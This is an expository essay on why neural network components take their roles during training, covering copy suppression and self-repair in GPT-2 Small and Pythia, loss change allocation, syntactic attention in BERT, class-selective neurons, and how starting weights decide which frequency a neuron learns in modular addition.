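A head that formed to suppress naive copying would produce the same measurements as one that formed to keep the model calibrated, so these measurements don't establish that L10H7 is there for calibration. In the made-up example above, the earlier parts of the model gave "love" a probability of 60%. If "love" is right in only 20% of such cases, this is both naive copying and overconfidence, and lowering the logit of "love" corrects both. The highest probability given to any token also falls from 60% to 42%, whatever the reason for the suppression. A head that formed because of tied embeddings and later began suppressing other repeated words would have this effect too.

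The measurements also come from the finished model, so they are evidence about L10H7's causal-role function, not about which errors strengthened its weights during training. McDougall and colleagues accept that the calibration result may be incidental, in which case they say "copy-suppression heads" would be a better description than "calibration heads".

All three theories also fail to explain why training would build a component to oppose parts of the model that copy too much, when it could have weakened those parts instead. Similarly, the units in the two-unit network could have solved their task with or without opposing each other. Copying may often help, and only a later head may have enough information about the context to correct it when it doesn't. Or the copying may have formed first, and training then made the nearest available improvement. Either explanation could be true of L10H7,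 and knowing its mechanism does not help to choose between them.

### What happens during training

McDougall and colleagues proposed tests that use checkpoints, and later work on Pythia comes close to running one of them. Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed several kinds of attention head through training in models of different sizes. Name movers emerged after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of text. Copy suppression heads appeared on the same timescale, though their speed and strength varied.

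This roughly fits the naive-copying theory, but the timescale is too coarse to show which came first. In Pythia, copy suppression also helps the model identify the indirect object because the heads suppress the wrong name, but in GPT-2 Small they suppress the right one. The effect on this task therefore cannot be the general reason such heads form.

Tigges and colleagues also found that heads can lose their roles. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, another head lost a different role as a third head took on more of it, and the model kept doing the task. A copy suppression head in a finished model may likewise have taken over the role from an earlier head. If so, the reason this head has the role would differ from the reason the model first acquired copy suppression.

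In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied the order of events more closely. Early in training, Pythia models do worse than chance at indirect object identification for a time. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they prefer "John" to "Mary". At the low point, after 2,000 steps, Pythia-160M chose the right name only 31.7% of the time. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout this phase.

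To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads that made the preference worse, using one set of prompts to choose the heads and another to test them. They replaced these heads' output at the end of each test prompt with an average taken from prompts in which no name was repeated. This improved the gap between the right and wrong logits by 0.804 in Pythia-160M and also improved it in the 410M and 1B models. They then changed which name these heads could read at the first mention of the repeated name, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The heads' contribution shifted towards the substituted name, so they were copying.

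Next, the researchers identified the head whose removal most weakened the finished model's preference for the right name, and traced that head back through training. In Pythia-160M, at the low point, the head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name and hardly affected that name's logit. A thousand steps later, it gave that mention 85% of its attention and lowered the name's logit. Suppression was also weak early in training and strong later in the 410M and 1B models.

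Copying the head's final weights into the model at its low point, with everything else unchanged, closed between 35% and 68% of the gap between the model's early and final preferences, depending on the model's size. So the missing suppression was a large part of what was wrong with the early model.

Nine other runs of Pythia-160M, with different seeds, data orders or starting weights, also performed worse than chance for a time, which is evidence that the sequence was not peculiar to one run. In two of the Stanford GPT-2 models, removing the later suppressing head had almost no effect at an early checkpoint, when the information about the repeated name was already making performance worse. The same order therefore seems to occur in models with and without tied embeddings.

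The results fit the naive-copying theory better than a version of the overconfidence theory that relies on extreme predictions. At the low point, Pythia-160M gave the wrong name an average probability of only 2.4% and the right name 1.2%. Suppression strengthened soon afterwards, even though the model was far from the range where more confidence brings almost no benefit. This evidence is weak because the prompts are artificial and the head may have formed in response to very different text. Dahiya and Blondin also chose suppressing heads by their effect on one task, and did not show that these heads, like L10H7, suppress copies everywhere.

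Suppression also appears after copying, but this order does not establish that copying caused it. Suppression may have become useful only once there was copying to suppress, as the theory holds, but Dahiya and Blondin point out that something in the training data could also produce this order. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to change how copying develops during training and see whether suppression changes with it.

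### Self-repair and backup heads

Negative heads also affect the results of ablating other parts of a model. When researchers ablate the name movers in GPT-2 Small, later heads make up for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. L10H7 contributes to self-repair because it suppresses "John" less once the name movers no longer predict "John". McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 and a second negative head, L11H10, accounted for 39% of the self-repair in this task.

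Other heads, called backup heads, compensate differently. They normally attend less to a name when the name movers have already copied it. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend to the name and copy it themselves. This makes them look like spare parts, but it doesn't show that training produced them as a precaution.

One early explanation of this kind was dropout, a training technique that sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero at each step. A network trained this way cannot depend on any one value being available, so we would expect it to develop substitutes.

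Dropout during training does not explain self-repair in general. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair in several model families, including Pythia, which was trained without dropout according to McDougall and colleagues. They measured how much a head contributes directly to the correct token's logit, then ablated the head and measured how far that logit fell. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. On a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data, many heads showed some repair, although the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original contribution.

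Part of the repair involves no substitute at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length, a step known as LayerNorm. Removing a head often makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, a head in the last layer with nothing else downstream changes the correct logit by

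(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S is 2% larger than S′. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling alone offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect when averaged over many layers, though they treat this figure as a rough guide.

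Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier components. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The negative heads contribute in a similar way, and neither effect requires the model to have learned to compensate for a missing head.

A more general reason to doubt that backup heads formed as a precaution is that training without dropout never removes a head the way a researcher does. Compensating for a missing head therefore cannot have lowered the loss, so the gradient could not have strengthened a component for doing it. The ability to compensate would then be a by-product, even if the heads that have it are useful for other reasons.

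Rushing and Nanda report that backup name movers sometimes copy names in ordinary text even when the rest of the model is intact. One possible explanation is that the residual stream holds a provisional answer, which each layer improves where it can. Several heads might then be able to copy a name, but once the earliest one had done so, the others would have nothing to add. If a researcher removed that head, a later one would copy the name instead.

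Rushing and Nanda regard this hypothesis as speculative and list evidence against it. For example, some basic kinds of head do not seem to be repaired at all. The Pythia results show that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout may still have made the backup heads in GPT-2 Small stronger or more numerous. Testing this would require training the same model with and without dropout and comparing the heads that form.

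## Why is the finished network not enough?

McDougall and colleagues could work out how L10H7 operates by experimenting on the finished GPT-2 Small. A researcher can ablate part of a head, see how the predictions change, then restore the weights and try something else. Theories about why the head formed are harder to test because they are claims about what training would have produced under different conditions. If tied embeddings were responsible, the same model trained without them should have a weaker version of the head or none at all. Untying the embeddings in the finished model would show only how the existing head behaves without them.

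The finished network is not enough to explain why training gave a component its role, because different training histories can produce the same weights. Even a complete history covers only the run that took place, not how training would have gone under other conditions.

### Different histories can end in the same weights

The two-unit network reached the same weights, to three digits, from a head start in one run and from unequal learning rates in another. Different data could also have produced them. On a single input x, the network's loss is ½(1 − s)²x², so the input affects training only through its square. A step on the inputs 1 and 7 changes the weights exactly as a step on 5 and 5 does, because the squares average 25 in both cases. If one network trains only on positive numbers and another on their negatives, both pass through the same weights at every step, so someone with every checkpoint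 from both runs could not tell which network trained on which numbers.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, make a similar argument about deep networks. Machine unlearning means making a model forget particular training examples. One proposed test is whether the model's weights are close to those of a model that never saw the examples. Thudi and colleagues reject this test because two datasets with no example in common can lead to practically identical weights. Each training step normally uses the average gradient over a small batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. By sampling many batches, the researchers found substitute batches that left out the unwanted examples and still produced nearly the same steps, a method they call forging.

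According to *The Measure of Deception* (2025), a training history can be forged, but the batches needed to do it are extremely rare in realistic data. Weights therefore cannot prove a history, though some histories are far more plausible than others. If we find a French neuron, we can safely infer that the model trained on some French. The neuron's weights are much weaker evidence about whether it first formed to detect accented letters.

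Developers can remove much of this uncertainty by recording the data, the random seed and the checkpoints. But even with a perfect record, they would not know whether the neuron would have formed if the training data had contained half as much French.

### How ablation can mislead

In a blog post, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Naomi Saphra describes several ways in which ablation can mislead researchers.

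Removing a vestigial component may harm the network because other parts have adapted to it. Suppose an attention head adds 2 to a certain logit early in training, when this is helpful. Later the addition becomes harmful, and training compensates by making another part of the network subtract a constant 2. The network would now do just as well with both removed. But if a researcher ablates only the head, the subtraction remains, the logit is 2 too low and the loss rises. This makes the head look important, although it only offsets the correction for its own output.

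By-products can look important too. In the version of the two-unit network where unit 1 starts with negative weights, the sign of unit 1's internal value is a by-product that never lowered the loss. But reversing that sign in the finished network changes the slope from 1 to about −0.98 and raises the loss from zero to about 1.96.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a component because ablating it from the finished network has no effect. The network may have needed it early in training to reach its final solution. Saphra compares such a component to webbing that evolves for gliding before an animal has wings.

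### Dividing the fall in loss among the weights

Researchers can avoid some of these mistakes by measuring when a component was lowering the loss. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, introduced a method for this called Loss Change Allocation. At each training step, they multiply the slope of the loss with respect to each weight by the change in that weight:

Aₜ,ᵢ = (∂L/∂θᵢ at step t) × (change in θᵢ during step t)

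The sum over all weights is approximately the change in the loss at that step. The sum over all steps for one weight is that weight's share of the total change, and adding the shares of all the weights in a component gives the component's share. A negative share means the changes to the component's weights lowered the loss.

Under gradient flow, no weight can have a positive share of the change in loss. In real training, noise from small batches can move a weight in a direction that raises the loss on the whole training set. Momentum, which many optimisers use to carry over part of the previous steps, can do the same. When Lan and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, only 50.66% of the weights that affected the loss lowered it in an average step.

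The formula is also inaccurate for large steps, because the slope changes during the step. If L = ½w² and w moves from 1 to 0.2, the slope at the start is 1 and the formula gives a change of −0.8, but the loss falls by only 0.48. In ResNet-20, errors of this kind overstated the total fall by nearly 1,200%. Lan and colleagues reduced the error to about 0.03% by averaging the slopes at the start, middle and end of each step, counting the middle four times. In the example, the average is (1 + 4 × 0.6 + 0.2)/6 = 0.6, and multiplying it by the step of −0.8 gives exactly −0.48.

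The method is slow because it needs gradients over the whole training set at every step. For ResNet-20, which has only 273,066 weights, each step took 18 to 20 seconds on one graphics processor.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, adapted the idea to language models by comparing saved checkpoints. For each example, they divided the change in loss among directions in weight space, each of which can combine many weights. They grouped examples whose loss fell at similar times along the same direction. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, while grouping them by direction also picked out the examples that required carrying.

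This gets closer to explaining why training shaped a component as it did, because it connects a change in the weights with the examples that improved as a result. It assumes that examples that improve together in this way depend on the same skill.

### A component that lost its job

Suppose component A detects accented letters and lowers a model's loss on French text from 1.0 to 0.6. Component B then learns to recognise French words in general and lowers the loss to 0.3. B now covers nearly everything A did, so ablating A at the end of training raises the loss only to 0.32.

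If only A's weights changed in the first stage and only B's in the second, Loss Change Allocation attributes a loss reduction of 0.4 to A and 0.3 to B, for a total of 0.7. A was therefore responsible for more than half of the improvement, even though the finished model hardly needs it.

Ablating B alone would return the loss to 0.6, provided A still works as before, and ablating both would return it to 1.0. Ablating A and B separately raises the loss by 0.02 and 0.30. The sum of these increases is 0.38 less than the increase from ablating both, because either component can provide that much of the reduction in loss without the other.

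None of these figures shows how the model would have turned out if A had never formed. To find out, a researcher would have to train it again while preventing A from forming. The result might be any of the following.

| Final loss without A | Explanation |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | B would have formed anyway and accounted for the whole fall |
| 0.9 | B could not develop properly without A, so A was a scaffold |
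| 0.2 | A had held back something better |

All three are compatible with the same allocation and the same ablation results. Loss Change Allocation divides up the fall in loss in one run, but doesn't show how other parts would have changed if a component had been missing.

Lan and colleagues found a real example of this in ResNet-20. The movements of both the first and last layers raised the loss overall, which suggests that the network would train better if those layers stayed fixed. When the researchers froze the first layer at its random starting weights, the final loss did not improve, because neighbouring layers lowered the loss by less. Freezing the last layer also made its neighbours lower the loss by less, but the network trained better. Only retraining revealed this difference, because the allocations for the two layers had the same sign.

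Attempts to trace a behaviour to particular training examples face the same ambiguity. Biderman and colleagues point out that some methods estimate what would happen if developers reshuffled the data and trained again, while others hold the actual run fixed and estimate how much each example contributed to that model. Researchers often confuse these two questions.

### Saphra's case against "interpretability creationism"

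Saphra made the general argument for studying training as well as the finished network in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in the online magazine The Gradient. The title refers to methods that look only at a model's final state and ignore how it developed. She compares their explanations to just-so stories about how the leopard got its spots.

One of Saphra's examples concerns grammar. Researchers had found that words closely linked in a sentence's grammatical structure also have similar representations inside language models, which could be evidence that the models process sentences grammatically. But pairs such as "football match" are also common combinations, so a model that had learned only which words tend to occur together might produce the same pattern. Saphra argues that evidence from training makes the grammatical explanation more credible for some models, because they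 learn local relations first and learn longer ones more easily when they can build them out of short, familiar phrases.

Her own research had a similar problem. She and her co-authors had trained text classifiers from different seeds and found that the classifiers fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that training had trapped the models in separate regions, but one cluster might have contained slower models that would eventually join the other. They examined checkpoints and found that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some other models did move to the better cluster.

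Saphra proposes that researchers who analyse a finished model should repeat the analysis on several earlier checkpoints. She accepts that they can establish some facts from the finished model alone, such as that a neuron becomes active when the text has a certain property. She also says that watching training is not enough to support causal claims, which require interventions.

Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* sets out the types of evidence more systematically: observational, correlational and causal. Each type can concern a single moment or development over time. The title refers to the tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird that lays eggs with markings unique to each female. European scientists first assumed that the markings were camouflage, but the naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested that they help a prinia tell her own eggs from those that cuckoo finches lay in her nest.

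| Type of evidence | Egg markings | A structure in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Observational, single moment | The eggs have swirls and speckles | A finished model has both the structure and an ability |
| Correlational, single moment | The cuckoo finch's favourite hosts have more individual markings than other birds | Models with more of the structure have more of the ability |
| Causal, single moment | – | Removing the structure from a finished model reduces the ability |
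| Observational, over time | Markings are more elaborate on continents with a longer history of such parasites | The structure appears shortly before the ability |
| Causal, over time | Birds that spread to islands without the parasites gradually lose their markings | Suppressing the structure during training reduces the ability |

### Syntactic attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues collected most of these types of evidence about one structure. They studied BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head might connect "builds" with its object, "nests", and another might connect "nests" with "ugly". The researchers call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

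To measure it, they chose the head that best matched each type of grammatical relation. They took the word that head linked most strongly to a given word as a guess at that word's grammatical parent. The score is the percentage of correct guesses. They measured grammatical ability separately, using pairs of sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

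Earlier researchers had shown that the specialised heads exist in finished models and that removing them does more harm than removing other heads. For the reasons given above, Chen and colleagues considered this weak evidence that the structure is essential for grammar. They also compared 25 BERT models trained from different seeds and found no significant correlation between the strength of the structure and either grammatical ability or loss. The structure could still be useful because, as Saphra notes, random variation may not change it enough to affect performance.

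The order of events during training was more informative. In three runs with different seeds, the structure appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, as the loss began to fall steeply. Soon afterwards, grammatical ability rose suddenly. As with copying and suppression in Pythia, the order alone does not show that one caused the other.

Chen and colleagues therefore intervened in training. They changed the objective to

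usual loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

where the attention for each pair of words comes from whichever heads link them most strongly. A positive λ penalises this attention and suppresses the structure, while a negative λ rewards it. These are the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, with the loss measured on hidden words alone.

| Training | Loss | Grammatical accuracy |
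|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the structure prevented the sudden rise in grammatical ability. Promoting it made the structure appear earlier, and grammatical ability also rose earlier but finished no higher than in ordinary training.

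The lower grammatical accuracy under suppression is unlikely to result only from general damage caused by changing the objective. Promotion raised the loss considerably, and by more than suppression did, but left grammatical accuracy unchanged. The penalty may still have affected some other pattern closely connected with the structure, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

The paper describes the structure as necessary for grammatical ability, which is somewhat too strong. Guessing would give 50%. The ordinary models scored 24 points above that, and the suppressed models still scored 17 points above it. The paper also says that the model eventually represents some grammatical abilities in other ways.

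The last row of the table resembles the case in which A held back something better. Models in which the researchers suppressed the structure with a penalty for only 3,000 steps had a slightly lower loss than ordinary models, and developed the structure sooner and more strongly once the penalty ended. Chen and colleagues think the structure competes early in training with another strategy, which relies more on distant words. The improvement faded with longer training. The other strategy had begun to develop by about 6,000 steps, and when suppression continued well past that point, the structure never increased suddenly.

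These experiments show that the structure affected what the models learned, but not what made the structure form. To find that out, researchers would have to vary the text, the architecture or the original objective and see whether the heads still specialised.

### Neurons left over from early training

Image classifiers contain class-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one class of image, such as pictures of dogs. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) showed that networks need very little of this selectivity, even though it looks like an obvious part of how they recognise dogs. Adding a penalty for selectivity during training reduced it by a factor of 2.5 in one network without affecting accuracy. Reducing it nearly to zero lowered accuracy by only about 2%, and increasing it made every network tested worse. It is therefore puzzling that training produces this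 selectivity.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for the answer in the training of ResNet-50, a larger image classifier. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

(average response to its favourite class − average response to the others) / (sum of the two averages)

A neuron whose activation averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training data). In the early and intermediate layers, it then fell quickly over the next few epochs, though not to zero.

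In two of the three groups of those layers, ablating the most selective neurons did more damage in the early epochs than later. But at every stage it did less damage than ablating neurons at random. This alone would be weak evidence that the selective neurons had once been important, so the researchers also changed when the penalty began. A strong penalty from the start made the final network clearly less accurate, but accuracy hardly suffered if the penalty began after the first epoch or later.

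Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons in the finished network's early and intermediate layers are left over from a brief period when they were useful. Biderman and colleagues accept this as the explanation of Leavitt and Morcos's result. The last group of layers is an exception, since its neurons stay selective and remain important to the finished network.

A strong penalty on selectivity harmed the network, but a weak one made little difference even when applied from the start of training. When the researchers removed a strong penalty after the first few epochs, the network took 20 or more epochs to recover, so early selectivity may speed up learning without being necessary. Strongly encouraging selectivity in the first epochs also harmed the network. Either change temporarily made it predict some classes too often, so part of the damage may have come from disturbing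 training at a sensitive time.

It is also unclear why selectivity helped early in training. Ranadive and colleagues found that early and late layers represented images in similar ways during the first epochs. They speculate that the network is still close to linear at this stage, so its later layers can use class information from the earlier ones as a crude shortcut. Their main experiments used only one architecture and one image dataset.

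## Why did this component take the role and not another?

We could know exactly why early training in an image classifier favours neurons that respond to a single class and still not know why one neuron responds to dogs and its neighbour to boats.

### Components that can change places

All the neurons in a layer receive the same inputs, and the next part of the network receives the sum of their contributions. If we swap two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the sum stays the same, so the network computes the same function. This is called permutation symmetry. A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ equivalent orderings. Attention heads in the same layer also add their outputs together, so the twelve heads in a layer of GPT-2 Small have 479,001,600 equivalent orderings.

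Heads within a layer are interchangeable, so nothing in the task explains why the copy suppression head, L10H7, is head 7 rather than another head in layer 10. The layer does matter, because a head can suppress only what earlier parts of the model have already begun to predict. This may be why L10H7 is near the end of the model.

Two neurons in a layer that start with identical weights get identical gradients at every step, regardless of the data or their order, so they stay identical. As in the two-unit network, swapping the starting weights of two neurons swaps their final roles. Unless training treats neurons differently, as dropout does, only their starting weights can explain why two neurons in the same layer end up with different roles.

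We can reach this conclusion without an experiment, but we learn little from it. It would be more useful to know which property of the starting weights mattered and how it led to the role.

### A network that adds on a clock face

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an answer of this kind for a small network. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 22 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 23. For 15 and 12, the remainder is 4, just as adding 12 hours to 15 o'clock on a 23-hour clock gives 4 o'clock.

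The network has one layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron has an input weight for every number and an output weight for every possible answer. It adds the input weights of the two numbers it receives and applies ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. It multiplies the result by each output weight to get its contribution to that answer's score.

After training on all 529 pairs of numbers, the weights of every neuron follow a wave:

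input weight for number j = A cos(ωj + φ)

output weight for answer j = B cos(ωj + ψ)

Here ω is 360° × k/23, where the frequency k is the number of cycles the wave completes on the clock face, a whole number from 1 to 11. A and B are the sizes of the two waves, and the phases φ and ψ determine where their peaks fall. Each neuron has a single frequency, and its output phase is twice its input phase.

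The doubled phase makes sense if the neuron squares its input, which is easier to analyse than ReLU. For inputs x and y, squaring the sum of two waves produces a wave in x + y:

(cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ))² = 2 cos²(ω(x − y)/2) × (1 + cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ))

The new wave has phase 2φ. When the neuron multiplies it by output weights that also have phase 2φ, one of the resulting terms is cos(ω(x + y − j)), which is largest when j is the correct answer.

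The other terms depend on φ and can favour wrong answers. But the 512 neurons have phases spread evenly around the circle, so these terms largely cancel when the network adds up the contributions. He et al. compare this to a majority vote. In an idealised version with squaring and perfectly even phases, the scores for 3 + 5 are proportional to 10.5 for 8 (the correct answer), 4.75 for 6 and 10, and −1 for the rest. 6 and 10 score higher than the other wrong answers because they are twice 3 and twice 5. The correct answer still scores highest, and larger weights make the network more confident in it.

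To test this explanation, the researchers replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squaring and absolute value, which treat positive and negative inputs alike. It fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with functions such as cubing, whose output just flips sign when the input does.

### How a neuron comes to have one frequency

A neuron's weights start out random. Any list of 23 numbers is the sum of a constant and 11 waves, one for each frequency, so every neuron begins as a mixture of all 11 frequencies. Training has to reduce that mixture to a single frequency.

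When all the weights are very small, the network gives every answer a probability close to 1/23, so no neuron has much effect on the errors that the others receive. Each neuron trains almost as if it were alone. The frequencies within it also develop separately, because of the symmetry of the task. For one frequency in one neuron, let D = 2φ − ψ be the misalignment between its input and output waves. With squaring in place of ReLU, the sizes of the waves grow at these rates, where p is 23:

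dA/dt = 2pAB cos D and dB/dt = pA² cos D

A frequency's waves grow quickly if their phases are well aligned. If the phases are 90° out of alignment, the waves do not grow at first. If they are further out, the waves shrink until the phases have turned to within 90° of alignment. The phases turn towards alignment during training, and the waves grow faster as they do.

If both waves of a frequency start at the same size κ, we can eliminate A and follow just B and D:

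dB/dt = p(2B² − κ²) cos D and dD/dt = −p(6B − κ²/B) sin D

Two frequencies in the same neuron can start at the same size, with one perfectly aligned and the other 60° out of alignment. The second then grows half as fast at first, because the cosine of 60° is 0.5. Solving the equations gives the following sizes over time, as multiples of the starting size.

| Size of the aligned frequency | Size of the other | Misalignment of the other | Ratio of sizes |
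|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60° | 1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 6° | 1.2 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.2° | 2.0 |
| 100 | 8.8 | 0.04° | 11 |

The second frequency starts out less well aligned, but by the time the first has doubled in size, the second is only 6° out of alignment and not much smaller. An aligned frequency grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its size, so one that is twice as large grows four times as fast. Even a small lead therefore increases the ratio between the two sizes over time. In the two-unit network, growth was proportional to size, so the ratio between the units stayed the same.

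Starting size can easily outweigh alignment. By the same equations, the misaligned frequency would keep up in the long run if it started only about 8% larger. The two best-aligned frequencies are also usually closer in alignment than the two in this example. If the 11 misalignments are random, the smallest averages 15° and the next smallest 30°.

He et al. prove that when all the frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment will dominate, with high probability for large p. In their simulations with varied starting sizes and misalignments, frequencies that started larger and better aligned were larger after the same amount of training. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because a frequency's starting values, like a lottery ticket, determine whether it wins.

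In this setting, someone could predict the role a neuron will take in training from its 46 starting weights alone, without looking at the other 511 neurons.

### Several questions about one neuron

The contest explains why a neuron ends up with, say, frequency 7 rather than frequency 4. The neuron has a frequency at all because of the task. Adding 1 to either input moves the correct answer one place round the clock, wherever it started. Waves suit this symmetry because moving a wave round the clock changes its phase but not its frequency, which is also why the frequencies develop separately. If someone had assigned the correct answers at random, there would be no such reason to expect waves.

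| Question | Explanation | A change that should alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the neuron's pattern consist of waves? | The task has the symmetry of a clock | Assigning the answers at random |
| Why does one frequency dominate? | Growth accelerates with size, so small leads widen | Starting with weights so large that training barely changes them |
| Why frequency 7 in this neuron? | It had the best combination of starting size and alignment | Giving the neuron other starting weights |
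| Why does every frequency appear somewhere? | Hundreds of neurons hold separate contests | Using far fewer neurons |

The spread of frequencies in the last row is certainly useful, but it is easy to misread as an organised division of labour. He and colleagues built networks of 128 neurons with fixed weight sizes and varied the number of frequencies. The loss fell from 1.64 with one frequency to 0.029 with four and practically zero with all 11. Restricting the phases to a fifth of the circle raised the loss to 4.82.

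The spread is useful, but it could have arisen without the neurons influencing one another's frequencies. If each neuron's frequency depends only on its own random start, 512 neurons will almost certainly cover all 11 frequencies, with about 47 neurons for each. Twenty neurons would miss one or two frequencies on average. According to the theory, random starting phases also lead to the even spread of phases.

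### Two other explanations of the waves

Morwani and co-authors, whose earlier work He and colleagues discuss, explain the same waves differently, using margin maximisation. The margin is the amount by which the correct answer's score exceeds the scores of the alternatives. On this account, networks learn waves because waves make the margin as large as possible for weights of a given overall size.

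The margin argument explains why training ends in waves, but not how it gets there. It would apply to any training method that produced the largest margin. Because of permutation symmetry, every ordering of the neurons has the same margin, so the argument can't be used to predict which neuron gets frequency 7. He et al. connect the two accounts by showing that when the weights are small, lowering the usual loss is approximately the same as raising the average margin.

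In Kunin and colleagues' theory, Alternating Gradient Flows, the data can determine which frequencies a network learns first. The theory describes training from very small weights as two repeating stages. In the first, neurons that are still too small to affect the output turn towards directions that would reduce the remaining error, until one of them grows large enough to affect it. In the second, the neurons that are already large adjust together, which changes the error left for the small neurons to reduce.

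The theory also applies to modular addition with a more general way of representing numbers, in which the network receives each number as a fixed pattern rotated by that many places. In one experiment with 20 numbers and 18 neurons, the pattern contained three frequencies, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned them from strongest to weakest. In the theory, the minimum waiting time for each new frequency depends on the inverse cube of its strength, so a frequency half as strong has a minimum wait eight times as long, other things being equal.

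The reduction in loss from each frequency is proportional to the square of its strength, so the first accounts for about 76% of the total, the second for 19% and the third for 5%. In this network, frequency 1 came first because of how the researchers represented the numbers. The standard representation, which He and colleagues used, gives each number its own input, so all frequencies have equal strength. The data then do not favour any frequency, and the starting weights break the tie.

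The two accounts also differ on why neurons learn different frequencies. In the theory of Kunin and colleagues, once a group of neurons has learned the strongest frequency, that frequency disappears from the remaining error, and the neurons that are still small then learn the next strongest. What they learn therefore depends on what other neurons have already learned, whereas in the account by He and colleagues the early contests are independent. Both networks end with groups of neurons at different frequencies and with varied phases, so we cannot tell from this pattern alone which process produced it.

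### What the proofs assume

He and colleagues prove their main results for neurons that square their inputs, trained by gradient flow from very small starting weights. Their 512-neuron network instead used ReLU and AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Such adjustments can matter, since moving every weight at the same speed in the two-unit network left a much smaller lead than gradient flow did. The ReLU network ended with the pattern that the theory predicts, but the proofs do not show that the same contest produced it.

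Squaring also works worse in practice. The neurons that start well aligned grow so much faster than the rest that they dominate the output, which often makes training unstable. With ReLU, the neurons end up at similar sizes. In a separate analysis of ReLU, a neuron that starts with a single frequency mostly keeps it, but also picks up small amounts of that frequency's multiples.

The explanation is also more complicated when the network does not see every pair. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained it on three quarters of the pairs with strong weight decay. The network first memorised the training pairs. By then each neuron had a leading frequency but still contained remnants of others, and the network failed on new pairs unless it had seen the same two numbers in the opposite order. Weight decay then shrank the remnants, and accuracy on new pairs rose towards 100%. This delayed success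 on unseen examples is called grokking. Here, a full explanation of why a neuron has only one frequency must include weight decay as well as the early contest.

### Which details recur in language models

Kunin and colleagues note that researchers have found similar waves in large language models doing arithmetic. This suggests that the symmetry of addition matters in those models too, but it doesn't show that their neurons acquired their frequencies through the same kind of competition. Language models have many layers, learn their own representations of numbers and train on much more than addition.

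Part of the theory extends to attention heads in a simplified transformer. Kunin and colleagues analysed one with a single layer of attention, without the usual nonlinear functions, that learns to fit a line to examples in its input. The inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Each head whose weights are still small turns towards the direction of greatest variation that no active head has learned, and the first head whose weights grow large enough learns it. The heads' starting weights determine which head fills each role, in an order set by the data.

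No comparable theory exists for full language models, so researchers compare runs with different seeds. If a role appears in every run, its existence cannot depend on one run's particular starting weights. Its location does depend on something random if a different component takes the role in another run. A new seed often changes both the starting weights and the order of the data, so researchers need runs that change only one of them to separate their effects.

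Tigges and colleagues found that the overall mechanisms in the Pythia models stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes, but the components involved changed considerably. In Rivière and Trott's study of small models, the layers containing the heads most responsible for distinguishing the meanings of ambiguous words varied from seed to seed.

This variation between layers is more surprising than a change of head number, because permutation symmetry applies only within a layer. If a role moves between layers, training must have found different ways to arrange the computation, and the choice between them needs further explanation.

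Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that when an ability is only just emerging, models trained from different seeds can form clusters like those of Saphra's text classifiers, and that different clusters can use different mechanisms. A component's strength can also vary with little effect on performance, as attention to grammatical relations did across 25 BERT models.

Biderman and colleagues object to descriptions such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects". They argue that if a different neuron takes this role with every seed, the description concerns a detail of one network, and a scientific theory should describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same across seeds. That is reasonable for a general theory, but someone editing a particular model still needs to know which neuron to edit, and may want to know why that neuron took the role.

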